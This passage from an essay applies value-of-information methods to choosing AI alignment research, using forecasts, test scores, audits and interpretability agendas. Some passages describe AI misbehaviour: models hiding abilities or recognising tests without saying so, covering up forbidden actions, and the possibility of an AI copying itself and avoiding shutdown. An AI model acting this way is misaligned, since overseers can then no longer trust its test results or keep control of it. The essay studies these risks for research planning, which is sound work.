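The ratio of three to 70, about 4%, is not a failure rate, because a company can close a team for reasons unrelated to its ideas, and an agenda can stay active for years without achieving its aim. The reviewers also split and merge agendas every year, so comparing the 2023 and 2025 lists would not show what became of each one. They rely on public information and admit that they mostly capture problems that someone can already write a paper about. By contrast, the trials behind Glynn and colleagues' priors included unpublished ones.

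So neither the survey nor the review gives a success rate. To get one, a funder would have to record each project's aim at the start and check years later whether the project achieved it. Even a short record would help. If 4 of 20 projects succeeded, a 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 6% to 44%, which is wide but rules out the more extreme optimistic and pessimistic estimates.

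### What avoiding a catastrophe is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) puts a money value on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone, much as health economists do for illness. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head.

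In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between ordinary consumption and spending to reduce the risk. The catastrophe either happens or does not at the end of a ten-year period. If spending is x, the risk is

risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money could remove, and α determines how quickly money removes that share. Jones starts with a risk of 1%, half of it removable, and assumes that spending a year's output would eliminate half of the removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the whole period, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

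| Assumption | Starting value | Lower value and best spending | Higher value and best spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 1% | 0.5%: 8.3% of GDP | 2%: 23.2% |
| Share of risk that money can remove | 50% | 20%: 5.9% | 80%: 20.8% |
| Share of removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP | 50% | 20%: 7.2% | 80%: 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10m | $5m: 8.3% | $15m: 20.2% |
| Years until the catastrophe | 10 | 5: 16.9% | 20: 10.2% |

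Optimal spending falls if money becomes less effective, because it buys less safety, but also if money becomes much more effective, because less is needed. These results give no weight to people not yet born. Counting one future generation the size of the present population raises optimal spending to 29.5% of GDP. The largest uncertainty about the number of people affected is therefore the moral question of whether to count future generations.

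The answers in the table are all large because each row changes one assumption by a moderate amount. Larger changes can bring optimal spending down to zero, as happens if the risk is only 0.1% or if money can remove only a tenth of it. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%.

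Each of these runs finds the best spending level for someone who already knows that run's values. The 8.1% is therefore an average of fully informed choices, and the best choice for someone who does not know the values could be different. The EVPI of the spending decision is the gap in welfare between choosing with and without that knowledge. Jones does not calculate it, but an economist could by averaging the welfare from each spending level over all the runs.

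Alignment research would most directly inform two inputs: the share of the risk that money can remove, and how quickly money can remove it. Jones has almost no evidence on either, and treats every value from zero to one, or nearly one, as equally likely. In the bladder cancer example, a similarly uninformative prior almost doubled the estimated value of a trial.

The value of a life is much better established. At that value, cutting the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point for about 340 million Americans would be worth $34 billion. With stakes this large, a study can look worth its cost even if it has only a tiny chance of improving a decision. The result then depends on the size of that chance, which is the input with the least evidence behind it.

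### How far apart the forecasts are

Jones's simulations use risks between 0% and 2%, or up to 10% in a second version. Published forecasts cover a wider range. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were specialists in the subject. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting shorter-term events.

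At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. "Existential catastrophe" covered both human extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. Participants read, forecast and argued over eight weeks, with the sceptics spending a median of 80 hours and the worried group 31. By the end, the median was 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

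Averaging the two final medians would give a risk of about 10%, which neither group's typical member believes. A combined prior should therefore have two peaks, as with the experts who expected 30 and 60 relapses. The experts' views are also not independent evidence. For both groups, one of the most informative things to learn was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030.

Another survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used a broader idea of catastrophe and asked experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Even with pragmatic measures to reduce the risks, the experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5% for all 24 and above 10% for five, including dangerous AI capabilities and the centralisation of power.

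These forecasts are closer to the inputs required for a decision model, because they give a probability of harm under a particular course of action. But that course of action combines many measures, so a funder choosing between interpretability and better monitoring would need a separate forecast for each.

### Which questions would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has also scored questions by what it calls "value of information". For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then suggested earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would change the estimate a lot. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers.

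Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and their answers helped the researchers choose a shorter list for a careful survey. In that survey, eight superforecasters and 11 experts estimated how likely each event was and what the extinction risk would be if it happened. Each expert saw only some of the questions, so each expert score comes from four to six people.

The score measures how far a person expects the answer to move their forecast. Let U be extinction and c the earlier event. Then

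score = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

where D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero when the forecast doesn't move. The researchers divided the score by its highest possible value, which a person would get from learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction. The result is the share of the person's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove.

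| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the danger | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling, or using their money or the internet | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
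| By 2070, AI investment is high, experts find alignment very difficult and politicians pay too little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and aligned, according to tests and experts | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The question about aligned AI was about 40 times as informative to the experts as to the superforecasters. This may be partly because some superforecasters assumed that a world without aligned AI would also lack very capable AI, and would therefore be safer. The experts' average estimate of the extinction risk was 16.8%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. If a funder used these informativeness scores to choose research, its choice would depend heavily on whom it asked.

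Individual answers also have a large effect on the averages. One superforecaster gave the 2030 event in the second row a probability of 0.5%, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. This person's score was 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

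Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting websites (P = 0.025). The popular questions were a weak comparison, though, because their writers were not trying to predict extinction.

Even the best near-term questions left most of the uncertainty unresolved. Questions with answers due by 2030 reduced the experts' uncertainty by an average of 0.63%, compared with 5.9% for later questions. In the study of disagreement, one of the best near-term questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The answer would narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5,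 a reduction of roughly 5%.

Several answers together could change forecasts more than a single answer. Seven superforecasters, whose average estimate of extinction risk was 0.94%, considered four of the top events in combination. They would raise that estimate to about 10% if all four happened, a factor of 10.7, and lower it to about 0.3% if none did. A single study is unlikely to settle four such questions, but a programme of studies might settle parts of several.

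These scores have the same weakness as the measure that values a study by the variance it removes. They count changes in belief even when those changes don't affect what anyone does. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples in which an event has a 20% chance of happening. A worried person with a forecast of 25% would move to 6.2% if the event happened and 29.7% if it did not. A sceptic with a forecast of 1% would move to 3.37% or 0.41%. Learning whether the event happened removes about 5% of the worried person's uncertainty and 9.5% of the sceptic's.

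Suppose both must decide whether to pay for a safeguard that is worth its cost only if the risk is above 5%. The worried person would pay whatever the answer and the sceptic would always decline, so the question has no value for this decision. If the threshold were 10%, the answer would change the worried person's decision but not the sceptic's. The scores would be the same at either threshold. To turn them into EVSI, a funder would have to add the options and the loss from choosing wrongly.

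One of the 75 questions might eventually help estimate the missing success rate, although it was not included in the main survey. In 2030, the leaders of alignment organisations would estimate how far research by named organisations since 2022 had reduced the chance that someone builds unaligned transformative AI. Their answers would still be opinions about their own field.

### Test scores and real harm

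Alignment researchers have plenty of measurements in only one area, tests on AI models. A developer can run a test thousands of times in a day, whereas a cancer trial may take years to recruit its patients. But a test score is a surrogate outcome, because it is hard to know what a better score means for harm in actual use.

A developer might train a model on cases like those in a misbehaviour test and see its score improve. The model may have learned to behave well in general, or only in cases like those. A separate audit that looks for misbehaviour in other situations could help the developer tell which.

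A low rate of misbehaviour on the test can therefore mean different things, depending on how the developer achieved it. A similar problem arises in medicine when a drug prevents recurrences without prolonging life. But developers can keep training a model until it does well on a particular test, whereas a drug does not change in response to the scan doctors use to assess it. Relying on the score may then weaken its link to the outcome.

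For an EVSI calculation, doubt about whether a test score carries over to other situations matters more than sampling error. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a good score carries over. Running the test a million times would measure the score almost perfectly but leave the 50% unchanged. Adding an audit would make the study more valuable, because the audit could reveal that the score doesn't carry over. But an audit is also a test, so the developer would still have to judge how its results relate to harm among real users.

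The link between test scores and real harm may also weaken as models become more capable. Arb Research explains that a model that can tell a test from real use might hide dangerous abilities during testing. Critics of tests for deception complain that the scenarios are artificial, in which case a bad score may exaggerate the danger. Since a score could be wrong in either direction, a prior for its link to real harm should be wide.

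### How long a finding would matter

A finding about today's models may become less useful as AI improves, and forecasts of how fast it will improve differ widely. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reported that heads of leading AI companies thought AI could reach human-level performance in a wide range of fields within two to five years. In the disagreement study, the median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. Both estimates date from 2023, before much of the recent progress.

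These forecasts concern different events, but counting from the end of 2026, the end of the company heads' range would give a horizon of about four years, and the worried group's median one of about 19. If a finding is worth the same amount in every year it remains useful, and later years are discounted at 3.5%, then with a 19-year horizon a one-year study is worth about 12.7 times the yearly amount and a three-year study about 10.9 times. With a four-year horizon, the figures are 2.7 and 0.9. The extra two years of waiting reduce the value by about a seventh with the longer horizon and two thirds with the shorter one.

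The arrival of more capable AI is only a rough guide to the horizon. A test result for one model may stop being useful when the developer replaces that model, perhaps within months. A general finding about how training affects behaviour could stay useful much longer if it also holds for newer models. A funder would need to set a separate horizon for each study, as health economists do when a rival drug is about to arrive.

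### Costs, uptake and the full list

The cost of a study is the easiest input to find, since the funder can read it in the proposal. For whole agendas, Arb Research's review gives rough estimates of full-time staff but no funding figures. For example, it estimates that 30 to 60 people work on tests for scheming (when an AI system hides its aims from its overseers) and 10 to 20 work on tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves.

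Uptake is much harder to estimate, and O'Brien and colleagues' importance ratings are based on assumed uptake. A funder would need a record of what developers planned before a study and what they did afterwards. None of the surveys or reviews above includes one.

In the table below, "measured" includes counts and budgets as well as test results. "Elicited" means someone has asked experts or forecasters for a number.

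| Input | Best evidence in alignment research | Status | Usual source in health research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | A list of about 70 agendas, without the decisions they would inform | Missing, except where a funder can name one decision | Current practice and guidelines |
| Level of risk | Median forecasts of 0.12% and 20% for the same catastrophe | Elicited | Registers and trial data |
| Chance that research succeeds | Ratings of importance and tractability | Missing | Earlier trials, pilot studies or experts |
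| Effect on a test | Test scores and audits | Measured | Trial outcomes |
| Link from tests to harm | None in the surveys and reviews above | Missing | Published models and patient surveys |
| Value of avoiding harm | About $10 million per life | Measured for people alive now | QALYs and a threshold |
| Number of people affected | National or world population, with or without future people | Measured for people alive now | Disease registers |
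| Decision horizon | Median forecasts of 2045 and 2450 for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future | Elicited | An assumption, often 5 to 20 years |
| Cost and delay | Project budgets and rough staff numbers | Measured for a single study | The funding application |
| Uptake by developers | Ratings that assume full uptake | Missing | An assumption, sometimes checked against past practice |

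## A worked calculation for an alignment decision

If a funder can name the decision a study would inform, it can fill the remaining gaps with assumptions and find out which assumptions matter. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

An AI developer is considering a new alignment training method that would add $2 million to the cost of each model release. The developer's best estimate is that the method would prevent one serious incident per release, such as an AI agent wiping a customer's database, and that each incident does $1 million of damage. On these figures, the developer should not adopt the method, because it would pay $2 million to avoid $1 million of damage.

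The developer's prior for the number of incidents avoided per release is normal, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. This implies a 37% chance that the method prevents more than two incidents and so is worth its cost, and an equal chance that it causes incidents, perhaps by teaching the model to hide its misbehaviour.

For $1 million, an outside team could audit the method and estimate how many incidents it avoids. The audit's error variance equals the prior variance, so the developer should weight the audit's result and the prior mean equally. If the result is five incidents avoided, the updated estimate is three, and adopting the method has an expected net benefit of $1 million per release. Any audit result above three incidents would justify adoption.

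Before the audit, the possible updated estimates of net benefit have a standard deviation of √(9/2), or $2.12 million. The formula for the invented trial also works here, with m as the size of the expected loss from adopting:

EVSI = $2.12m × 0.3570 − $1m × 0.3187 = $0.44m per release

The audit has a 32% chance of leading the developer to adopt the method, with an average gain of $1.38 million per release when it does. If the result applies to the next four releases, the audit is worth about $1.75 million before discounting. Subtracting the audit's cost gives an expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) of $0.75 million.

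### Changing two inputs

Suppose each incident does $10 million of damage instead of $1 million. The method now has an expected net benefit of $8 million per release, so without an audit the developer should adopt it. An audit is still useful because it has a 35% chance of leading the developer to drop the method. EVSI rises to about $5.1 million per release.

If the method's cost had also risen tenfold, EVSI would have risen exactly tenfold, to $4.4 million. The rest of the increase comes from the cost staying the same, which lowers the method's break-even point from two incidents avoided to 0.2. That is slightly closer to the expected figure of one, so the audit is more likely to change the decision.

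Now return to $1 million per incident, but suppose the auditors can only measure how often the model misbehaves in staged scenarios. The method's effect on this surrogate outcome has a correlation of 0.3 with its effect on real incidents. The audit is as precise as before about its own measure, but the standard deviation of the updated estimates falls from $2.12 million to 0.3 × $2.12 million, or $0.64 million:

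EVSI = $0.64m × 0.1161 − $1m × 0.0581 = $0.016m per release

The developer will adopt the method only if the audit raises its estimate of the method's value by at least $1 million per release, which this audit rarely does. The chance of adoption falls from 32% to 6%, and the average gain after adoption falls from $1.38 million to $0.27 million. Cutting the correlation to less than a third therefore cuts EVSI to about a twenty-eighth. A larger audit would not help much, because even measuring behaviour in the staged scenarios without error would be worth only $0.24 million over four releases.

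| Damage per incident | Best choice without an audit | EVSI per release, measuring real incidents | EVSI per release, correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | Do not adopt | $0.44m | $0.016m |
| $2m | Either | $1.69m | $0.51m |
| $10m | Adopt | $5.1m | $0.32m |

The weaker audit is worth more when incidents cost $2 million than when they cost $10 million. At $2 million, the two options are tied, so even weak evidence can be enough to choose between them. At $10 million, a mistake would cost more, but adoption looks safe enough that a weak audit has only about a 10% chance of changing the decision.

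### What one must believe for the audit to pay

A developer that doubts its inputs can calculate how far each one could fall before the audit stopped paying for itself. The audit costs $1 million and informs four releases, so it must be worth at least $0.25 million per release. The table shows the results, changing one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Damage per incident | $1m | $0.81m |
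| Correlation between the audit's measure and real incidents | 1 | 0.74 |
| Standard deviation of the prior | 3 incidents | 2.5 incidents |
| Releases to which the result applies | 4 | 3 |
| Chance that the developer acts on the result | 100% | 57% |

The developer now only needs to know whether the correlation is likely to be above 0.74, not its exact value. That is a demanding requirement for a test in staged scenarios. If incidents do $10 million of damage, a correlation of 0.28 is enough.

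The audit would still be worth its cost if only one of these held: a correlation of 0.9, an 80% chance of acting on the result, or a horizon of three releases. If all three held, its value would fall to $0.87 million, which is less than it costs.

Woods and colleagues recommend a similar approach for health funders who lack the time or data for a full analysis. Their spreadsheet shows how the maximum a funder should pay for a study changes with different assumptions. In their invented example, a health programme costs $450,000, but removing all uncertainty about its main outcome is worth only $17,800.

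Break-even analysis still depends on the form of the model. The normal prior makes very large effects extremely unlikely, which may be wrong for AI. Suppose each release also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and the method would halve that chance. That reduction alone would be worth $5 million per release, more than twice the method's cost. An audit that counts ordinary incidents would reveal almost nothing about this benefit.

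### Choosing between studies in one agenda

The developer could also choose among several studies of the same training method. A short benchmark test costs $0.2 million and has the same relative precision as the audit, but its measure correlates at 0.5 with real incidents. Doubling the audit's size costs $2 million and halves the error variance.

| Study | Cost | Value over four releases | ENBS at $1m per incident | ENBS at $10m per incident |
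|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | $0.2m | $0.39m | +$0.19m | +$5.3m |
| Audit | $1m | $1.75m | +$0.75m | +$19.2m |
| Double-size audit | $2m | $2.23m | +$0.23m | +$23.2m |

The value column assumes $1 million per incident. The standard audit is best at that figure, and the double-size audit at $10 million. The benchmark comes last at both figures, so the developer can reject it without settling how much damage an incident does. The comparison is fairly reliable because all three studies inform the same decision and share most of their assumptions.

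Interpretability researchers have faced choices of this kind. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how a Google DeepMind team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can label. For the first half of the year, the team tried to improve scores for how well the parts reconstructed the original activity, but Nanda reports learning little from this. The team then tested the technique on practical tasks. It helped suggest unexpected explanations of a model's behaviour, but simpler methods were better at detecting a concept the researchers already had in mind.

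An EVSI calculation for such a test looks feasible. The options were to continue with the technique, limit it to certain tasks or drop it. The outcome was performance against simpler methods, and a wrong choice would waste months of researchers' time. Nanda's team now uses a rule of thumb instead. Researchers can follow their curiosity for about two weeks, and then they look for an objective task that would show whether they have found something true and useful. If they cannot find one, they change their approach or topic. This rule limits the time lost to a failed idea without requiring an estimate of its chance of success, but it could end work that needs longer to show results.

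### The interpretability team's decision

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a choice between whole research agendas at Anthropic. The interpretability team had mainly pursued a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour that they do not mention in their written reasoning, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues some basic science on how models think and generalise.

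Lindsey gives several reasons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more misbehaviour. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has also proved hard to obtain. In EVSI terms, the team thinks the stakes of near-term decisions have risen and the older agenda is unlikely to produce results in time to improve them.

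Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, its December 2025 statement, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that researchers can work on directly and measure. According to Nanda, work must meet three criteria for the team to select it: it is essential to a good outcome from advanced AI, interpretability researchers are especially suited to it, and they can study it on today's models. The team does not estimate the value of the work that meets these criteria.

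An attempt to write the Anthropic team's choice as a decision problem would start like this:

| Needed for the calculation | Near-term safety work | Full understanding of mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Later decisions it would improve | Whether to release a model, rely on a monitor or change the training | Not yet known |
| Outcome measure | Hidden misbehaviour caught, or incidents avoided | Share of a network explained, with no known link to incidents |
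| Prior | Experts could supply one, with help from test results | Experts could supply one, but they disagree |
| Time to results | Up to 18 months | Unknown |

The prior for the older agenda would be wide, and recent evidence has made some researchers more optimistic. Much of the field had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make the neurons very hard to interpret individually. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the main evidence for this. In image models with ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in an early model. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied language models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1%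 of the cases they sampled. They published this ten days before Lindsey's update.

Experts could still turn such evidence into a probability that the agenda will succeed. But the calculation fails because it also requires an estimate of the net benefit of success. Nobody can say which decisions a complete account of a model's mechanisms would change, or how many incidents those changes would prevent.

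Suppose, using invented numbers, that near-term work would avoid $20 million of damage, and that the same team could instead pursue full understanding with a 10% chance of success. Ignoring discounting, pursuing full understanding is the better choice only if success would be worth more than $200 million. If the findings about neurons raised the chance of success to 30%, this threshold would fall to about $67 million. The new evidence would therefore change the decision only for someone who valued success at between $67 million and $200 million.

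A funder could also put a prior on the value of success. If the chance of success is 10%, and success is equally likely to be worth $50 million or $1 billion, the older agenda has an expected value of $52.5 million and is the better choice. The EVPI for the value of success is $7.5 million, because half the time the funder would gain $15 million by switching to near-term work. This figure rests on invented numbers, and the funder can't calculate an EVSI because no study could reveal the value of success now. That value depends on what later AI systems can do and which other safeguards exist by then.

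The timing of advanced AI would also affect the choice. The Global Priorities Project, which proposed an early model of the cost-effectiveness of extra spending on AI safety, noted that direct safety work is preferable if human-level AI arrives soon, while theory and building the field matter more if it arrives later. The project planned to estimate many of the model's inputs itself and to use records of past predictions to judge how well people foresee which safety work will be useful.

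### Options that nobody can list beforehand

Many researchers would object that this calculation misses a research agenda's main purpose, which is to create options nobody has yet imagined. A recent example is the natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used it while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it.

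A funder in 2020 could hardly have listed this tool among its options. Even one missing option can badly distort an estimate, as in the British model of acute coronary syndrome. An estimate that counts only known decisions will therefore tend to undervalue long-term research.

But near-term work can also produce unexpected tools. Nanda describes how Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised its safety tests, which made its results look too good. Researchers compared the model's internal activity when it was told it was in a test and when it was told it was talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference, which seemed to stop the model from recognising the tests. This very simple method solved a practical problem without requiring a full account of the model's mechanisms.

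The possibility of unforeseen options is therefore a reason to spend more on research in general, but it does not show which agenda to fund. To choose between agendas, a funder would need evidence that one kind of research produces more useful surprises than another. Without that evidence, the funder can still use a break-even calculation to decide whether to keep funding an agenda on a small scale. A $3 million team is worth funding if it has more than a 3% chance of producing something worth $100 million, whatever that turns out to be.

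### False precision and hidden numbers

Critics of agenda-level estimates also say that precise figures hide how little anyone knows. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) gives them some support. Six researchers estimated the relative value of nine grants that were already four years old. They first compared pairs of grants, and most then estimated the values again by comparing each grant with a reference grant. A researcher's two 90% intervals for the same grant often did not overlap.

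After an hour of discussion, the participants' estimates mostly overlapped. This overlap is weak evidence of accuracy, because people may defer to one another and very wide intervals overlap easily. One participant's interval for one grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000. The participants were also judging past grants, whose results they could partly observe, while a funder must judge a proposal before the work begins.

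The same experiment supports the usual reply, that unaided judgement also relies on numbers but leaves them unstated. If the participants had only discussed the grants, nobody would have discovered how inconsistent their valuations were. The process took 20 to 40 hours in total. Sempere thinks such quick comparisons could help with minor decisions, but recommends setting out each step from a grant to its effects for important ones.

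Sempere tried this for research at Oxford on the politics of AI. Sempere multiplies a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most tasks) before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind is the developer, and a 5-percentage-point rise, from 50% to 55%, in the chance that it goes well. These figures multiply to 0.162%, but Sempere reports a 0.081% reduction in existential risk, seemingly because the calculation also multiplies by the initial 50%. Sempere then replaces the single figures with ranges and reports 0.52%. Recalculating from those ranges gives about 0.05%, so the reported figure appears to have a misplaced decimal point.

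Readers can find both mistakes because Sempere wrote out the steps. A similar mistake in an unspoken judgement would be almost impossible to detect. Correcting the mistakes does not change the conclusion. Sempere values each 0.01 percentage point of risk reduction at $100 million to $1 billion, so even a 0.05% reduction is worth at least $500 million.

This robustness is also a weakness, because nearly any proposal would pass. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant for the research was $429,770. At the lower value, a grant of that size would pay for itself if it raised the chance of a good outcome in Sempere's scenario by little more than a thousandth of a percentage point. Nobody could reliably tell such a grant from one with no effect. The estimate is useful for finding the assumption that matters most, but not for ranking proposals.

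Vague outcomes are another problem. A participant in the discussion of *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* argued that one question's figure, a 5% improvement in policy, was badly defined and that almost any clarification would greatly change the answer. A funder can partly avoid this problem by choosing an outcome that someone could later check, such as the number of serious incidents.

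### What funders do instead

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of AI safety work, aims to maximise expected value but does not try to calculate it precisely. Its *Hits-Based Giving* explains that many opportunities lack the data for confident forecasts, and that the organisation suspects its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. Instead, staff often consider a grant's best and worst plausible outcomes. They also forecast the grant's chance of success and track those forecasts over time.

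Both intuition and models can be too optimistic, so optimism is not a reason to prefer either. The organisation still compares grants with a minimum expected return, which plays much the same role as NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold. Deciding that a grant meets this minimum requires at least a rough estimate of its value.

Break-even analysis would fit easily into this process. Suppose a $1 million grant would do $100 million of good in the best case and $20 million of harm in the worst, and these are the only possibilities. The grant is worth making if the best case has a probability above 17.5%. Staff could then discuss whether they think the probability is that high, without agreeing on an exact figure.

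In AI policy, Open Philanthropy has often been unsure whether success would help or harm. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* calls this "sign uncertainty" and says that it can greatly reduce the expected value of pursuing a goal. Sign uncertainty can also make research more valuable. A policy that is equally likely to do $10 million of good or $10 million of harm has an expected value of zero, but learning which it would do is worth $5 million.

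Open Philanthropy's strategy was broadly consistent with this reasoning. According to Berger and Oehlsen in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, it supported academic research, new institutions and training in its early years because few interventions were obviously helpful. It funded people who disagreed about the risks and the solutions, and still tests different approaches and adapts as it learns. As far as these accounts show, it has not published a figure for how much it expects to learn from each approach. *Should Open Philanthropy build detailed quantitative models which estimate global catastrophic risk?* criticised it in 2024 for having spent $828 million on such risks without publishing a detailed model of their size. Publishing one would help outsiders check its priorities, but a model of total risk would not show which research agenda reduces that risk most.

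### The precedent from basic science

Health agencies do not use VOI for basic science, so they offer no precedent for estimating the value of whole research agendas. Health funders must still divide their money between basic and applied research, even without an estimate, but that does not show that EVSI can improve the choice when nobody can name the later decisions the research would inform.

A funder could calculate EVSI for studies close to a decision, use break-even figures where one or two inputs are missing, and choose between long-term agendas by judgement. These categories need not match the labels researchers give their work. Some interpretability studies are close to a decision, while work on training methods may be far from one if no developer would consider using the results.

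That judgement would improve with a record of past projects' aims and results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) contains part of such a record. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal system that would find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027, described how it would judge success, and completed the goal on 6 October 2026. But it had expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and gave no probability. If it gave probabilities for a few dozen goals, others could check whether its forecasts were too optimistic and use the results to set priors for later projects.
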